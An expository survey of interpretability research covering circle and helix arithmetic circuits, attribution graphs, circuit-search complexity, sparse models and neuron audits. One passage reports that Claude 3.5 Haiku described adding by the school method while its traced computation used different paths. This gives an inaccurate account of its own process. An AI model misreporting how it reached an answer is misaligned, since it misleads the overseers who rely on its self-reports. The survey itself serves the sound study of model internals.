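The explanation might not even apply to another small network trained on the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar one-layer networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer and mostly used the method just described, which they call the clock. The other, whose attention never varied with the input, used a different method, which they call the pizza.

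The pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but instead of adding their angles it takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards half past six. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which neurons can compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The clock method requires multiplication, which is easier with attention that depends on the input.

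The method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. The same goes for 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers. In general, the two methods give these scores for one frequency:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

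Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have taken 75% as partial confirmation. Using several circles makes up for the weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

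Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a network's design can make it learn a qualitatively different algorithm, and some of their networks learned neither the clock nor the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups have only the right answer in common. In the example above, frequency 1 favoured 16, 17 and 18, while frequency 50 favoured 17, 69 and 78.

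Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For addition modulo 113, four frequencies chosen at random are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer's score will beat every other by a tenth of its own value. For a modulus of a million, 12 are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs.

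Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. Someone who wants to know why a network fails on particular pairs needs to know whether it is a clock or a pizza. The more general description is more useful for predicting what a new network will learn. It may also extend to slightly harder tasks. *Assign and Add* found the same periodic mechanism in a small model that first has to look up the values of variables, and the model used it whether a problem contained numbers or variables. (*Assign and Add* (2026) is a study of how such models combine two skills.)

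### A helix in larger models

Language models learn ordinary addition, in which 50 + 80 is 130, from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in three models of six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and the other two about 80%.

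They found that the models represent a number a approximately as

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

These nine values, mapped into the residual stream, form a generalized helix. The first value grows steadily with the number, and each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit. On it, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle with T = 2 shows that the answer is odd.

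To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a problem that GPT-J had solved, changed the first number and then patched information about the original number back in. Patching the whole stream raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34, while patching only what the nine-value helix predicted raised it by 7.21. A standard compression method with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect.

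They also located the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that into an answer. The helix doesn't capture everything about how these models represent numbers, though. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5 and round down, the compression method preserved more of the information the task needed than the helix did.

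Circles may appear in ordinary addition because a model writes long numbers in pieces. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch with numbers that span several tokens, they have to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. When each number fits in one token, whether circles appear depends on details of training. A model may also use ordinary addition where modular addition would seem more natural. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as weekdays and months.

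### How to build an attribution graph

Nanda and colleagues could examine the whole network because it did only one thing. A commercial language model does many things with the same parts, so Anthropic's researchers trace one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a diagram for this called an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows show how they affect one another.

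The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, called a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its few active features to predict what an MLP block will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding its own input. In the version they use, a feature can also contribute to the output of later blocks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from 2024, the replacement has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

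The replacement is not accurate enough to use on its own. Even in a simpler 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. For the prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the true MLP output minus the replacement's estimate of it. They also fix the attention patterns at the values recorded in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model. This is not evidence that it works in the same way, because the error terms would make even a useless replacement match.

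With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to feature t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t)

where s runs over the earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms, and each product is the strength of one arrow. In an invented example, a feature for "the answer ends in 5" has an input of 10. Of this, 7 comes from a feature for "6 plus 9", 2 from other features and 1 from an error term. The researchers can explain the first two amounts by following the arrows further back. They can't do this for the third, because nothing leads into an error term.

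Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node influences the answer along all paths and keeps the most influential nodes. If the feature for "6 plus 9" supplies 70% of another feature's input, and that feature supplies half of the answer's input, the first feature has an influence of 35% through this path. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that error terms and pruned nodes played no part. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

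The researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand and form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. Because the graph describes only the replacement model, they test the hypothesis by changing features in the original model.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found two main paths that run in parallel.

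One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

The "6 plus 9" feature is like an entry in a memorized addition table. The model needs such entries because one neuron or transcoder feature can't recognize a sum directly. Suppose a single feature were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but inactive for all sums other than 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so

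input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The features for the approximate size barely changed. This answer doesn't by itself rule out the method taught in school, since 39 + 59 is also 98. The features for approximate sums are better evidence against that method, because it doesn't use them. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the explanation doesn't predict every result.

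Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model also uses the "6 plus 9" feature outside written sums, including in lists of references, where few people would think to look for addition. For example, the feature was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

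They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in this conversation contained the same features and the same two paths as before. The model described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the one they had traced.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition and to do it separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the school method. It learns to add because training strengthens whatever produces the right answer, whether or not that matches the explanation. A person might also estimate an answer and then describe the school method. Because of this mismatch, researchers can't learn how a model works just by asking it.

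The traces of GPT-J and Claude partly agree. Ameisen and colleagues see the two paths in Claude as high-precision and low-precision versions of the calculation on circles. But some of the features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles. The traces come from different models and different tools, so it is hard to say whether the models add differently or the tools show different aspects of a similar method.

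### What the graphs leave out

Addition is a favourable case because researchers can plot a feature's activity for every possible input, which they can't do for a feature about refusing requests. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some addition features when they relied on ordinary text alone. They thought the "6 plus 9" feature responded to sums ending in 5, and corrected this only after plotting its activity for all 10,000 problems.

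Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token of the answer. At three hours per graph, tracing a whole 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

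The error terms sometimes hide all of the computation that researchers want to trace. In one test, a user asked for a program to steal passwords, disguising the request with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. Developers would especially want an explanation in cases like this one, but a replacement trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual text.

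Attribution graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because the method fixes those patterns in advance. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". This is the same task as in the "Miss Harrow" example, which researchers had explained in very small transformers four years earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the answer comes from "Sally" in the text, not why attention moved information from that word. Similarly, when the model correctly chose answer B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how it had recognized that 1945 was right.

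In principle, researchers can break down attention in the same way. If a query and a key are each a sum of features, the score for how well they match is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. For "Miss Harrow", the important pair would be "this token is Miss" and "the preceding token was Miss". This is difficult in practice because 235 active features on each token can produce about 55,000 feature pairs for one attention head and one pair of tokens.

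In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also traces why each attention head attends where it does, but without a replacement model. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode worked together to reproduce and extend attribution graphs.

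Computers can now produce the graphs fairly quickly. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators and reports averages of 46 minutes per graph for one model and 23 for another, on a single graphics processor. The effects of ablating individual features in these models matched the graphs' ranking of their importance only moderately well, with typical correlations of 0.64 and 0.57. Reading the graphs remains slow. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an algorithm draws and prunes the graph, but human experts still derive the final circuit from it.

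One way to reduce the work is to trace only how a model's computation differs from that of the base model it came from, as the graphs described in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) do. This could show what a stage of training changed, but not how the base model works.

### Why the search gets harder

Faster computers and better software would help with much of this, but the number of possible circuits is also a mathematical obstacle. Researchers usually want the smallest set of parts that can produce a behaviour on its own, since a larger set would contain parts that don't matter. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and each can be in the circuit or not, so there are 2⁴⁴⁸ (about 10¹³⁵) possible circuits of attention heads alone.

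In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this search are intractable, even for plain MLPs. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. The number of possibilities alone doesn't prove this, because an algorithm may not need to try them all. For many versions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

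These proofs concern the hardest possible networks, and trained ones may be easier to interpret. For example, Nanda and colleagues could exploit the very regular structure of the network that learned modular addition. Adolfi and colleagues identified more modest searches that computers can do efficiently. But their results rule out a general method that quickly finds the smallest circuit in any network, so practical methods have to take shortcuts.

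The shortcuts affect what researchers find. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticized earlier automatic methods in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* for relying on slow searches or inaccurate approximations. Their method uses training to decide which connections to remove. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) goes down to individual neurons and finds smaller circuits that still perform the task. Coarser methods had marked whole components as important, but many of the neurons inside them turned out to be irrelevant.

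Finding the smallest circuit might not be enough either, because several circuits can be equally small. Suppose a computation has ten steps and the network has two interchangeable parts for each. A minimal circuit needs one part from each pair, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different minimal circuits produce the right answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that real models contain some redundancy of this kind.

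Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that the problem occurs in very small trained networks, where they could search the possibilities systematically. Many different circuits reproduced the same logical function, and a single circuit could fit several explanations of what its parts computed. Further experiments, such as checking which parts are active in a normal run, can eliminate some candidates. But if two explanations agree on every intervention we can carry out, choosing between them depends on what the explanation is for.

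### Models built to have small circuits

Researchers can also change the model to make the search easier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections as a result, so the network could not easily spread a computation over many units.

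One of their tasks was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit they found is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

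Across a set of such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, which currently makes the method too expensive for any company to use for its best model. The researchers had also not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

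A sparse model could still help researchers guess how ordinary models perform the same task. But researchers would need to test that guess in an ordinary model, since Zhong and colleagues found that fixing the attention pattern was enough to make a network learn the "pizza" algorithm for addition instead of the "clock" algorithm.

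## Reading the neurons of large open models with AI agents

Models with few connections are easier to trace but take far more compute to train. Several teams have instead returned to the neurons of ordinary language models, using other language models to examine them. Their results suggest that people can understand most of these neurons. If so, the difficulty of explaining a single answer depends partly on how many neurons someone would have to follow at once.

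### Descriptions written by language models

Nobody can inspect 47 million neurons by hand. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this into an automatic procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with one neuron's activation on every token, and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron. A language model then uses only this explanation to guess the neuron's activations on a text. The explanation's score measures how closely the guesses follow the real activations. If the explanation is "words for boats", the guesses will be high on "ferry" and "canoe" but low on "Monday", so the score will be lower if the neuron also activates strongly on "Monday".

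They tried this on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

The scores were low partly because of the tools. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its own explanation and revised it, or when a more capable model wrote the explanations. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

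An explanation could also score well and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the same explanations more strictly. If a neuron represents boats, it should activate on every text that refers to boats and on no others, and changing it should change how the model handles boats. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test, and changing the neurons had little or none of the predicted effect.

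In 2024 the research laboratory Transluce automatically described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On its own measure, the descriptions scored 0.61 on average, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions that people had written for some of the neurons. The laboratory's later paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits made of neurons and reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. For questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. The neurons formed as sparse a set of features as the entries of a sparse autoencoder, without the need to train a second network.

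### What a modern neuron computes

Most recent language models use a more complicated neuron than the classic one. The newer type, called SwiGLU, computes two weighted sums of the residual stream h instead of one, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here g and u are the lists of weights for the two sums. The first factor is the gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero, so the gate determines how much the second factor, the input value u · h, contributes to the activation. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed direction d to the stream.

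| Gate sum g · h | Input value u · h | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows the gate is open, and the sign of the input value determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts d. These two cases are the neuron's poles, which can have different meanings. In the last two rows the gate is nearly closed, so the neuron adds very little.

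Kimi K2 uses neurons of this type. Each neuron has three lists of 7,168 weights, or 21,504 in total, so the model's 47 million neurons contain about a trillion of its 1.04 trillion parameters. A full description of the neurons would therefore cover most of the model, though not its attention heads.

Comparing the lists gives some information about what a neuron does. A neuron strengthens something already in the stream if its output direction resembles the direction it reads from, and weakens it if the two directions are opposite. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) made this comparison in 12 models and found that the typical neuron leaned towards strengthening in the earlier layers and towards weakening in the last ones.

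### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's team at Goodfire examined neurons in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, counting each pole separately. Based on audits he calls preliminary, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. The team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The percentages depend on whether one counts weak activations. One neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic* and more weakly on text about other sea voyages and steam engines, so it seems to respond to one subject if only strong activations count, but perhaps three if weak ones do too. Cammarata explains that tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. Many of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the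 preceding text. Counting strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons in small samples he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures.

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that interpretability rose by that much in three years. The 1.7% is the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons whose explanations predicted their activations well enough. The 90% is the share of poles in a different model that seemed to have a single main job when researchers studied them with better tools. A pole can have one main job even if its activations are hard to predict. Cammarata considers a single score unimportant, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

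He also says the team found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and his essay promised more detail in a companion paper. Kimi K3 has nearly 900 experts in each layer (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*). The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. All its figures on how few neurons a model needs come from that model, so the claim about Kimi K3 still needs comparable evidence.

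### Ablating the weak activations

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The experts it selects for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of these activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss is normally 2, a 2.9% rise brings it to 2.058, so even this large cut lowers the typical probability of the correct token only slightly, from 13.5% to 12.8%.

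This result measures how far the model relies on each token's strongest activations. It does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because predicting the next token may require a different 320. It also doesn't show whether anyone can understand the neurons that remain. An average can also hide serious damage in rare cases. A rise of 0.058 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from the correct token becoming about 330 times less likely in one prediction out of a hundred while the rest stay the same.

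Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations. This makes the weak activations, which most often seem to lack a common pattern, less worrying. If they contribute little, a description of the strong ones may be good enough for many purposes.

They also changed what counts as a single meaning. They grouped a neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons caused the activation and how it affected later neurons, rather than by whether a person would see the texts as related. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

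Grouping by circuit is reasonable because texts that look unrelated to a person may lead to the same computation. But it means that a neuron with one mode may not have a single meaning in the ordinary sense.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that can run experiments on a neuron to describe it. Showing a model some examples and taking its first answer is a more limited approach, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuronScope* that it struggles with neurons that have several meanings. Tigges and colleagues then tested their agents' descriptions in three ways.

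In the first test, a language model read a neuron's description and judged whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but not that they are precise, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell apart from random text than from a passage about Utah.

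Most neurons are also inactive most of the time, so 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both kinds of passage. In a million passages, it will correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 that strongly activate the neuron, but it will also flag 49,950 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will strongly activate the neuron.

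The second test was harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, then had a language model simulate its activations token by token from the description, and put these simulated values into the network. In the range where the neuron activates strongly, this recovered 73% of the restorable damage:

recovered share = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage the test could repair

The second quantity, the repairable damage, can be smaller than the total damage. In an invented example, ablation does 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 can be repaired. Recovering 73% of the repairable damage then repairs 5.84 units, or 58% of the total.

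This is better evidence than the detection score, because the description has to supply values that the rest of the model can use. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Even a random neuron responds to some tokens more than others, so a description might predict its activations even though the network does nothing useful with them. A description is less likely to repair damage to the model's predictions by chance.

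However, the 73% refers to ablating a single neuron while leaving the rest of the model intact. Nanda and colleagues passed a harder test by replacing most neurons in the modular addition network at once, but that network had only one layer. Replacing every neuron in Qwen3.6 with a simulation would pass errors from earlier neurons to later ones, which might amplify them.

In the third test, agents used each neuron's description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is similar to feature visualization for images. It shows that the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, but not what else might activate it more weakly.

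### What neurons add to the stream

Neurons can look even clearer when one examines what they add to the residual stream. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap did this in two posts from November 2026, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Its activation is negative in these cases, so it adds "John" by subtracting its fixed direction. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

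Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate a neuron's direction into words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much a small change in each number of the stream would change each number in the model's later output. Averaging this table over many places in many texts gives a rough conversion from a direction in the stream to the words it makes more likely.

The estimate that about 1% of neurons or fewer add two unrelated concepts at once comes from this approach, so it depends on the quality of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average, and that leaving them out makes the lens more reliable. Even a 1% rate, if it held in a model that needed 286,000 neurons for one token, would mean nearly 3,000 such neurons.

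Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps researchers compare neurons from different layers without translating between them.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a hypothetical example, a model that knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might use separate neurons for towers, France, landmarks and capital cities, each of which makes "Paris" a little more likely. Because each neuron's contribution makes sense by itself, distributed encoding is less of an obstacle than it would be with superposition. Researchers still have to find all the neurons involved and work out how their contributions combine.

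### More neurons per token in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November 2026 by a team using the name inneratom-ai, reports repeating the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which send every token through all of their neurons, and six used a mixture of experts. The replication fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, whereas Tigges and colleagues had fixed the number of neurons to keep and measured the loss.

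The share of neurons needed for each token fell with size in all four families of dense models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. By this measure, large models are cleaner than small ones.

But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number it needs per token therefore rises by a factor of

36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

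The other families show the same pattern.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

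The falling share agrees with earlier research. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* studied models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in 2023 and found that representations become sparser on average as models grow. *Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, studied models of up to 66 billion parameters and found many neurons in the early layers that never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Such neurons account for some of the sparsity, and they lower the share of neurons a model needs without making the others easier to understand.

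For a person who wants to understand an answer, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Describing each of the 286,000 neurons behind one token in ten words would take nearly 2.9 million words. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, it would take about 140,000 words, roughly the length of a long novel. Many of the same neurons would probably recur on the next token, so a whole answer would not need a completely new set of descriptions for each token, but the reader would have to keep track of which neurons were active when.

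The figure of 286,000 neurons is best read as an upper estimate. The test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always the most important, so a better selection might need fewer. The test also requires the model's prediction to stay almost unchanged. Transluce needed only about 100 neurons to control subject–verb agreement, because it was studying one choice and could ignore the rest of the model's behavior. Both results can be true of the same model, and they suggest that narrow questions will remain manageable for longer than broad ones.

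### The router and the shared expert

The replication also raised doubts about how much of the neurons' clarity comes from the mixture-of-experts design. In such a model, a trained router chooses the experts for each token (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*), so each expert processes only the tokens that the router selects for it.

Suppose the router sends only legal text to a particular expert. A neuron there that responds to the word "court" will never process a sentence about tennis, so it will look like a precise detector of courts of law, even though most of that precision comes from the router's filtering.

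In the models that inneratom-ai examined, expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two of the models, the team sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

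A defender could reply that the router is part of the model. If the neuron never receives sentences about tennis, "courts of law" correctly describes what it does in practice, though a full explanation would also have to include the router. The doubt does not apply to the Qwen3-32B audit, because that model is dense. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both designs.

It is also unclear whether the doubt applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team hadn't yet run the k-means check on that model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

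A second problem is simpler. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and did not include it in the 7.8% of neurons that they kept. With the shared expert included, the share is about 18%, which fits an expert of 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, 12% of them were needed to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. This is about 1.5 times the published share, but still a small part of the model. The team says it will next label neurons itself to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

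### From readable neurons to an understood model

Even if all these neurons are readable, the whole model may still be too large to describe briefly. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field's goal is contradictory, because researchers want a detailed description of a model whose weights fill terabytes, but want it short enough for a person to hold in mind. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they write, the model could probably be far smaller.

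The modular addition network supports them on this point. It can be explained in a few lines, so a few lines of ordinary code could replace it. A language model also has to store many unrelated facts, such as the name of a password-cracking program, that can't be worked out from a general rule.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a shorter explanation has to leave something out and will tend to omit unusual cases, which are often where a model is dangerous. They recommend starting from patterns across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every air molecule.

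Describing each of Kimi K2's 47 million neurons in ten words would take 470 million words. At six bytes per word, this is about 2.8 gigabytes, compared with two terabytes for the weights. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would still need three and a half years to finish. The descriptions would also omit most of what the weights specify, including how strongly each neuron affects the others.

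The argument is weaker against an explanation that nobody has to read in full. People can use an encyclopedia without holding it all in mind because they can look up the article they need. A long list of neuron descriptions could be useful in the same way if the descriptions are accurate and readers can find the relevant ones. The comparison is imperfect because a neuron's effect depends on other neurons, while an encyclopedia article mostly makes sense on its own.

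In a SwiGLU neuron, this dependence is built in. Suppose one earlier neuron raises the gate sum from 0 to 3, and another raises the input value from 0 to 2. Together they produce an activation of 5.72. Ablating either neuron reduces the activation to zero, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. Someone could have a perfect description of both earlier neurons and still not know that the later one activates only when both are active.

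Among 286,000 neurons there are about 41 billion pairs, most of them in different layers. In many pairs, the neurons will have no noticeable effect on each other, but researchers have to find out which ones do. Distributed patterns may matter too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations of AlexNet, an early image network, than individual neurons did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so better training might have made its neurons clearer, as it did in Cammarata's experiments.

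This helps explain how Jacob Hilton can estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models while Cammarata finds 90% of poles readable. Cammarata's percentage counts poles with a recognizable main job, while Hilton's covers the inner workings as a whole. There is no agreed unit for measuring those, so Hilton's figure is better read as a judgement of how much work remains. Understanding 0.01% of the pairs in this example would already mean understanding four million of them.

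According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts objects that Cammarata's essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, though in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he described the field's technical progress as incredible and its successes as quickly growing in number. If his objection also applies to the later studies, it is too strong, because starting with meaningful neurons removes at least one problem. It is still a fair warning that the problem of combining those neurons remains.

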